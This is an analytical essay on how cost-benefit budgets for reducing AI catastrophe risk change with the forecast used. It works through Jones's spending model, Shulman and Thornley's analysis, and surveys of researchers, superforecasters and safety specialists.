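# How AI safety budgets change with the choice of catastrophe forecast: researchers, superforecasters and safety specialists

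## The budget question and the disputed probability

Governments, charities and AI companies fund work meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe for humanity. How much they should spend is a question for cost-benefit analysis, which public agencies use to judge safety rules for roads, air and drinking water. The analyst compares what people would be willing to pay for the protection a programme offers with what the programme costs. For road safety, the estimate of what people would pay is based on records of crashes and deaths. AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there are no records from which to calculate a rate. There is no scientific way to establish the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, and anyone who wants a number has to rely on other people's educated guesses.

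A government or funder must choose how much to spend each year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. A programme that would cut the risk by a tenth removes one percentage point if the risk is 10%, but only a hundredth of a percentage point if the risk is 0.1%. The benefit is a hundred times smaller in the second case, although the staff, research and cost are the same.

The economist Jones (2025) modeled this choice in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and found that, in most of the cases he tried, it is worth spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) every year for the next decade. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). Jones starts from a 1% risk of extinction, but Gilson quotes him as saying "We don't quite know what the risk is". If he lowers the risk to 0.1% and changes nothing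 else, the best budget in his model is zero.

### The price of a small risk

American agencies value safety in dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains it with an example. If each of 100,000 people lowered their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, one fewer of them would die on average. If the average person would pay $100 for this reduction, the group would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life. The example doesn't put a price on any particular person's life, and the EPA warns that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death.

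*Willingness to pay* is the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk. In the EPA's example, it is $100 per person for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which implies $10 million per life. At the same price, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than American GDP per person, which he puts at about $85,000, but GDP is a yearly figure, while the $100,000 buys protection for all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Someone could pay it off over a decade or two.

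The $10 million value of a statistical life used here is a round figure, and it is now low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using the higher value would raise every benefit calculated here by 42%, a modest change compared with the disagreement about probability.

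The *baseline risk* is the probability of the bad outcome if nothing is spent to prevent it. If a programme would cut this risk from 3% to 2.7%, the reduction of 0.3 percentage points is worth $30,000 per person at $10 million a life. The remaining 2.7% adds nothing to the programme's value, because the programme does not reduce it.

Published forecasts usually assume some safety work, because most forecasters try to predict what will actually happen. In the forecasting tournament that supplies two of the main estimates, some participants defended low numbers by arguing that AI safety is a growing field or that regulation will reduce the risk. Anyone setting a budget who treats such a forecast as the risk without any safety spending will set the baseline somewhat too low.

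### Who is forecasting, and what

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together *domain experts*, chosen for their knowledge of a subject (in this case AI), and *superforecasters*, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts.

The word "superforecaster" comes from an earlier tournament, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions mostly concerned political events more than a month but less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The winning team put its best performers together in elite groups, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues,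 2014). Superforecasters have therefore shown skill on questions that were soon resolved. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI results with the institute, notes that there is limited evidence that this skill carries over to a technical subject and a date 78 years away.

People who give a probability of "doom" may also have different events in mind. Axios lists human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human control over society as things the word can cover. Three terms keep these apart:

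- *Extinction risk* is the probability that AI kills everyone by a stated date. The XPT's version also counts an outcome in which fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.
- A *catastrophe* is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With eight billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths.
- *Disempowerment* means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

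"The risk from AI" can mean the risk of extinction or of a catastrophe, and forecasts for the two differ widely. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13% for a catastrophe from AI by then. The AI experts gave 3% and 12%.

The value of a statistical life is a price for avoiding deaths, so it can't be applied directly to disempowerment, where people may go on living. If a survey respondent's 10% is split evenly between extinction and disempowerment, only the 5% for extinction can go directly into the calculation at $10 million a life. Disempowerment might be just as bad or worse, but no agency has set a price for avoiding it.

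Forecasts also depend on assumptions about the pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. The same experts' median is 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

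The forecast also depends on how a survey's answers are combined into one number. The *median* is the middle answer when all of them are put in order, and the *mean* is their sum divided by the number of people. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16% because the one very high answer pulls it up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered the most general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People can therefore argue for a large budget by quoting the mean or a small one by quoting the median, and either way they report the survey correctly.

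### Four headline medians

The table below uses medians throughout. Its last row comes from a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the wider field that studies threats to humanity's survival.

| Who answered | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (88 people) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts (29 people) | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
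| Machine-learning researchers (1,321 people) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Safety leaders (59 people) | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The last figure is about 66 times the first, but the four figures do not measure the same quantity. Only the lower two rows include disempowerment. The machine-learning researchers' forecast had no end date. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, and one of them attributed most of his or her probability to the downstream effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The timing also matters, because XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, while the safety leaders answered more than three years later.

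Selection also affects the estimates, most obviously in the last row. People who lead organisations devoted to preventing an AI disaster mostly chose that work because they already thought the danger was serious. They may be right, but their median can't stand in for what informed people in general believe.

Still, differences in wording and date cannot explain the whole spread. The top two rows come from the same question in the same tournament and year, yet the experts' figure is nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group materially changed the other's view. At least that part of the spread is real disagreement that more careful definitions will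 not remove.

### What the spread does to the sum

The simplest calculation takes each median at face value and multiplies it by $10 million a life to get the value of removing the whole risk. That value is $38,000 per person for the superforecasters' 0.38%, $300,000 for the experts' 3%, $500,000 for the machine-learning researchers' 5%, and $2.5 million for the safety leaders' 25%.

The first of these sums is large but possible. It is a little under half of one year's GDP per person, or $3,800 a year if paid over ten years. If anything, it is too high for people alive today, because many of them will die of other causes before part of the risk up to 2100 arises. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 is 0.03%.

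Some people are rich enough to pay the last sum, $2.5 million, but most could never do so. Jones gives average consumption in the United States as about $56,000 a year, so a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will consume about $2.2 million over the rest of their life, at today's level. Even if this person gave up all of that consumption, including food and housing, they would still be more than $250,000 short.

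What has gone wrong is that a price for small risks has been stretched over a very large one. <br>

*Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* defines the value of a statistical life as a value per unit of risk for small changes in risk. The EPA says its own rules typically lower a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 25% risk is 250 times that. For small changes, it is safe to assume that twice the reduction is worth twice the money, because the payments barely affect anyone's standard of living. That assumption fails for large changes, because the payments use up much more of a person's income. Paying $1,000 may mean giving up a holiday for someone with $56,000 a year, but someone with $11,000 would have to give up necessities and would pay it only for a much bigger gain in safety.

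A full calculation therefore has to account for how spending on safety reduces what people have left to consume. Jones's model does this. Once consumption has fallen by half, each further dollar is four times as painful to give up as the first. With this approach, a very high probability of catastrophe still justifies a very large budget, but the budget can no longer exceed what people have.

The simple sum also assumes that money could remove the whole risk, which no one has shown. Some of the danger may remain however much is spent, and the first billion dollars may achieve much more than the hundredth, or much less. Setting a budget therefore requires a formula that accounts for the probability of catastrophe, what people can afford and how much the spending reduces the risk. The next step is to find out how each group arrived at its estimate and convert the estimates to the same event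 and period, since budgets based on the raw medians would partly reflect differences in the questions. Comparing the resulting budgets shows how much they depend on the choice of forecaster. It then matters whether any group has earned more trust than the others, because the money has to be committed each year, long before anyone learns who was right. If no group has earned complete trust, the estimates have to be averaged in some way, and the method affects the budget.

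## How a catastrophe probability becomes a budget

Covid-19 led Jones to his formula. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. He treats extinction from AI like any other risk of death and calculates how much consumption people should give up now for a better chance of surviving the next decade.

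### The spending rule

The model has one representative person, who receives an income y over a period of some years (ten in the main case) and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The probability that it does is δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person picks the x that makes this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, with c + x = y

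Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consuming c. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β shrinks V by about 1% a year because it lies in the future. V covers only people alive now, so the calculation is selfish.

It makes sense to keep raising x until the last dollar costs as much as it gains. The cost is the utility that the dollar would have bought as consumption, u′(c). The gain is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, −δ′(x), multiplied by the value of the life it protects. At the best budget the two are equal, which economists call the first-order condition:

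u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari restates this in dollars. If a life is worth $10 million, people should keep paying as long as an extra dollar from each person lowers everyone's risk of death by more than 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying both sides of the condition by x, and then dividing by u′(c) × c, gives the version that Jones uses for his rough estimate:

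s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. On the right, δ(x) is the risk that remains at that level of spending. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, v, is a multiple of annual consumption. A value of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

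Jones puts the risk at 1% and the elasticity at 0.01 or more. An elasticity of 0.01 is very low, since 1% more spending would only lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by 180 gives 1.8%, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal. He calls the 0.01 plausible but offers no evidence for it, and Lashkari's slides have two question marks beside it.

If the elasticity were fixed, a risk ten times smaller would justify about a tenth as much spending, and any positive risk would justify some spending. But the elasticity depends on how much society already spends, so Jones has to specify how the risk responds to money at every level of spending.

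### How the risk responds to money

His risk function starts from the baseline risk, d, and has two other inputs. The *mitigable share*, f, is the fraction of the baseline risk that unlimited spending could remove. Effectiveness, k, is the part of the mitigable risk that one year's whole GDP would remove. If society spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the risk that remains is

d × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − k)ⁿ]

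Jones writes the same curve with an exponential. In his baseline case, d is 1%, f is 0.5 and k is 0.5. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%.

He also uses a lower value of life than in the rough estimate. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years, so $10 million becomes $7.5 million. After the 1% yearly discount, that is worth about 122 years of consumption.

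With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It is 8.3% at half the baseline risk and 23.2% at double the risk. The table lists these results and others from the same draft, each found by changing one input from its baseline value.

| Change from the baseline case | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
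| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Mitigable share 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Mitigable share 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| Effectiveness 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Doubling the risk raises the budget by less than half, because each additional sum removes less risk than the one before and comes out of a smaller remaining income. The budget is below 15.8% when spending is ineffective, because there is less risk reduction to buy, and also when spending is very effective, because a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction.

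Only the last row counts people beyond those alive today. It adds one future generation the size of the present one and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value of avoiding extinction. Another model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also supports a large budget, at least 10% of consumption a year, even at the low end of expert risk estimates.

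Lashkari doubts that safety spending is a separate choice, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A rule that slows a useful technology has costs that never appear in a safety budget, and Jones's x omits them.

### What happens when the inputs are uncertain

Nobody knows any of these inputs well, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times and computed the best budget for each draw. The baseline risk was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 2%. The mitigable share ranged from 0 to 1, effectiveness from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the risk arrives from 5 to 20 years.

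The average budget was 8.1% of GDP, but 33.1% of the draws gave a budget of zero. When Jones let the baseline risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of draws with a zero budget fell to 12.8%.

In the 0–2% case, 65.1% of draws gave a budget of at least 1% of GDP, and under 2% gave one above zero but below 1%. With these ranges, the model's budget is almost always either zero or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the 8.1% is an average of two very different kinds of answer. It also isn't the best single budget for someone who has to choose before learning the inputs, because each draw's budget is best only for someone who already knows them.

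### Why the answer can be exactly zero

The best budget is zero when the first dollar spent on safety brings less than a dollar of benefit. This can happen under Jones's risk function because the first dollar reduces risk by only a finite amount. Each later dollar reduces risk by less than the first, so none of them is worth spending either.

At the baseline, his formula values the benefit of the first dollar at

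10 × ln 2 × 0.5% × 122 ≈ $4.20

The return on the first dollar is the product of four numbers: the mitigable risk (0.5%), the value of life in years of consumption (122), the rate at which the mitigable risk starts to fall (about 0.69), and the number of years in the period (10). The rate is the natural logarithm of 2, which assumes that spending a full year's GDP would halve the mitigable risk. The first dollar therefore returns about $4.20 and is well worth spending. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, it returns only 42 cents, so Jones's budget falls to zero. The budget becomes positive once the baseline risk exceeds about 0.24%.

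The rough estimate and the full model can disagree sharply about small risks because the elasticity in the full model changes with spending. At the baseline budget it is 0.275, far above the 0.01 that Jones treats as a cautious minimum. But it falls toward zero as spending does, because a 1% increase in a very small budget adds very little money, and at very low budgets it drops below 0.01.

Under other risk functions, some spending is always worthwhile, however low the probability of extinction, because the first dollars are extremely productive and the curve starts with a vertical drop. No one has the data to show whether the real curve has this shape. A funder could argue that it does because the cheapest and most obvious safety measures come first. A sceptic could answer that small programmes achieve nothing until they are big enough to change what AI companies do.

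### A problem with the units

The 15.8% has a more basic problem, which neither Jones's drafts nor Lashkari's discussion mentions. It takes only Jones's own inputs to check.

Removing all the mitigable risk is worth 0.5% of 122 years of consumption, or 0.61 years, to each person, and that is the most anyone should pay for it. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, more than two and a half times that maximum, and removes only two-thirds of the mitigable risk.

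The problem seems to come from mixing two lengths of time. In the March 2025 draft, spending is a share of ten years' income, so 15.8% means paying 15.8% of income every year for ten years. The value of a remaining life, however, is set at about 122 times one year's consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, like the spending, it would be about 12 times one period's consumption. The formula therefore includes the risk reduction from ten years of payments but the lost consumption from only one.

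Once both sides use the same unit, the 10 drops out of the first-dollar calculation:

ln 2 × 0.5% × 122 ≈ $0.42

At Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on safety returns 42 cents, so optimal spending is zero. For example, giving up 1% of a year's consumption would cost the average American $560. If everyone did it, the risk would fall by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $230 per person.

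The result still fails if we read x as a payment made in a single year. One year of spending can't have ten years' worth of effect on the risk, so the 10 drops out again.

In the introduction to the same draft, the $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk is correctly spread over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5–10% of income a year before any adjustment for effectiveness. The model omits this step. Jones's January 2025 draft has the same formulas and footnotes, and his August 2025 slides repeat the calibration. In January 2026 Gilson still reported an average budget slightly above 8% of GDP, with no spending in about a third of the simulations.

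The correction is easy to apply. With a ten-year period, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the budget as dividing the risk by ten, so each of Jones's answers now belongs to a risk ten times as high:

| Baseline risk over ten years | Jones's budget, % of GDP a year | Budget with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | not among the cases above | 8.3 |
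| 10% | not among the cases above | 15.8 |
| 20% | not among the cases above | 23.2 |

With matching units, the budget rises above zero at a baseline risk of about 2.4%. At a 1% risk, it would rise above zero if spending one year's GDP removed about 81% of the mitigable risk instead of 50%. Counting one future generation also makes some spending worthwhile at 1%, but the budget is then 2.7% of GDP instead of 29.5%. The rough estimate of 1.8% shrinks to 0.18%. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that about five in six draws would give a budget of zero when the risk ranges up to 2%, and about half would when it ranges up to 10%.

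The best budget of zero at a 1% risk depends on the assumed shape of the risk function. If the mitigable risk instead shrinks with the square root of spending, (1 − k)ⁿ becomes (1 − k) to the power √n. Spending a full year's GDP still removes half of the mitigable risk, but the first dollars remove far more than before. With matching units and a 1% baseline risk, the best budget is now 0.34% of GDP a year, or roughly $105 billion for the United States. By coincidence, that is close to the third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion, that Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, calls easy to justify. At a 0.1% risk, the best budget on the same curve is about $1.3 billion a year.

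Two curves that show the same effect for $31 trillion of spending can therefore imply budgets that differ by $105 billion a year. The budgets differ only because the curves differ over the first fraction of a percent of GDP, the only part any government is likely to spend.

### Judging one programme at a time

To decide on a particular programme, a government needs to know the programme's cost and how much it lowers the risk, but not the whole curve. Shulman and Thornley argue this way in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the standard methods of American agencies.

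They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. The package includes vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They define a "global catastrophe" as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far more than the 10% of humanity in the forecasting tournament's definition.

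Shulman and Thornley assume that the package lowers the risk of such an event over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the event would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, comfortably more than the cost.

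The argument doesn't depend on valuing future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, exceeds the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

All this depends on the size of the cut in risk, and they support their figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment rather than a measurement. They imagine a great many worlds that match what we know about ours, and argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but it is far more optimistic than Jones's baseline curve, on which $400 billion would lower extinction risk from AI by less than 0.005 points. Their package does cover two other hazards, including engineered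 pandemics, for which countermeasures are much better understood. Even so, their assumption about how much the spending reduces risk explains much more of the difference between the two results than their forecast does.

#### The price of a life when everyone is at risk

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, values extinction as the sum of individual deaths, each at the price that agencies use for ordinary safety rules. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares that price with what the United States has spent on protection from asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion reduced the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people at risk, this comes to about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. At that price, Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut would be worth about $69 billion, and their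 package would fail a cost-benefit test.

Past spending is weak evidence of what people ought to pay, or even of what they want. Chevalier cites a survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence at all, and she suggests the public may find very small risks hard to judge. Her other explanation is that a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else for free, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 points is too expensive for the United States alone, but worth funding for a group of countries that split the bill.

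#### How much depends on the AI forecast

Shulman and Thornley take their risk figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.

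Ord defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential. That can include disempowerment, but Shulman and Thornley count the full 10% as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. Their total is too high to the extent that the 10% includes futures in which most people survive.

This hardly matters for the package as a whole. Without AI, the risk from pandemics and nuclear war would still be about 0.8% a decade, eight times the reduction the package needs. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, so a reader could dismiss the danger from AI entirely and still support almost everything on the list.

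The AI spending has to be justified separately, and its justification depends on the forecast. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. A programme's *break-even effectiveness* is the proportional cut in risk at which its benefit equals its cost. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% a decade, so the break-even effectiveness of the $10 billion is 0.15%. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the break-even effectiveness rises to 1.5%.

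## Surveys of machine-learning researchers and safety researchers

Ord's 10% for AI is one philosopher's judgement. The main source for the views of people who build the technology is a survey run in October 2023 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. For the survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, about 21,800 people. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

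Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to answer questions about it, so the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, the team offered $50 to some researchers and nothing to others. Those offered money were much more willing to reply, so the team extended the offer to everyone. For a survey that typically took 16 minutes, this was nearly $190 an hour.

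### Four questions about the worst outcomes

All respondents estimated the overall long-run impact of AI on humanity, assuming that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

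AI Impacts also asked each person one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version was how likely future AI advances were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version kept that outcome but narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general version, and is the only one of the four questions with a time limit.

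| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Overall impact is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median and mean estimates were higher. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between the groups' means.

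The overall-impact question assumes that machines will outdo people at everything, and it counts any extremely bad outcome, so its figures should be the highest in the table. Its mean is instead the lowest, perhaps because respondents assign less probability to catastrophe when they must divide 100% among five outcomes. Quoting a different question from the same survey can raise the mean from 9% to 19.4%.

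The deadline affects the answers less than the wording does. The mean for the next 100 years is 1.8 points below the mean with no deadline, and the medians are equal, so respondents seem to expect most of the risk within a century.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace explains that she wanted to include futures in which humanity effectively ends even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction. The share may be low, she says, because some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments.

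### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

The median rises from 5% on the general question to 10% on the loss-of-control question, but opinion hardly differs. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% on the general question and 51% on the loss-of-control question. People tend to choose round numbers, and at most about 3% of the answers to the general question fell between 5% and 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% passes one half.

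The median can be 5% even if as many as 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, because they are less than half of the sample. It would still be 5% if all of those respondents had answered 90%.

The mean depends on the size of the highest answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in twenty therefore gave 70% or more, and their answers account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. At least one in twenty gave 0%, but those answers lower the mean much less because no answer can be below zero. The 47% who gave at least 10% must have averaged more than 23%.

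Researchers' estimates of the risk have been fairly stable. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version that the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Yet over the same period, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

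In 2019 another team asked researchers from two of the conferences how likely they thought the same five outcomes were. The 524 participants gave the worst outcome a median probability of 2%, lower than the 5% figure.

### Newer surveys, and the source of the 3%

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026, when the creator of a Manifold prediction market on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend the deadline. The newest published answers to these questions are therefore more than three years old.

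A different figure has circulated since, that only 3% of AI researchers see extinction as their leading worry. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, for which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) had their own categories.

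The 3% is the share of respondents who named existential threat as their single biggest worry, so it doesn't contradict the 5%, which is a probability. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI ends humanity and a 90% chance that it fills the next election with false information may well name the false information. The AI Impacts respondents ranked dangers in much the same way. Of eleven scenarios, they most often thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern (86%), and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals was not among the top five. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own summary for Responsible AI UK, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger conclusion than a question about people's single biggest worry can support.

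O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. But a government has to choose a budget even if it refuses to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and a list of worries, however carefully sorted, gives it no number to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

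The two teams also give different response rates for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey because they count responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey. AI Impacts reports 4%, roughly the share who ended up in the final data.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher probabilities, but for a much milder event. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming society carries on as usual, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe hurricane can cause losses that large. These figures therefore can't replace a forecast of extinction, or of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

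Polling language models doesn't add an independent opinion either. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including the published polls.

### The researchers who didn't reply

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts could reach did not take part. AI Impacts points out that surveys with such long mailing lists usually get a response rate of around 10%, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

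If every researcher who did not respond would have answered 0% to the general question, the true mean would be 15% of 16.2%, or about 2.4%, and the true median would be zero. These are lower limits, and the real answers are surely not that lopsided, but non-response could distort the median more than the mean.

A milder assumption can be worked through by reweighting the answers. On the overall-impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and 42.2% gave less. Suppose that researchers in the more worried group were twice as likely to reply. Each of their answers should then count half as much, so their 57.8 parts become 28.9, while the others keep their 42.2. Among all researchers, the share giving at least 5% would be

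28.9 / (28.9 + 42.2) ≈ 41%

The median would then be below 5%. The mean would drop from 9% to between 6% and 8%, depending on where the lower answers fall between 0% and 5%.

A modest difference in response rates could change the median. If the more worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to reply as the less worried ones, with response rates of about 17% and 13%, for example, the two groups would be equally large in the full population. The headline median of 5% is therefore less robust than the sample of 2,778 respondents suggests, although a bias of this size would change the mean less than the choice of question does.

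Worry about AI may have affected who replied, most obviously among people who work on AI safety, some of whom wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave at least 5% on the overall-impact question and were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents would still be at 5% or above (47.5% of the original sample out of the 89.7% left). In a more direct check, AI Impacts found that the median on the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought.

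About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions on extinction. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66% and people in Asia 84%. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would, if anything, raise the estimates, because researchers who had studied there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions.

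These checks can't detect people who have thought little about the subject and declined because they find it silly. At least one person is known to have declined because of his opinion of the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected that some of them assume high-level machine intelligence will be built.

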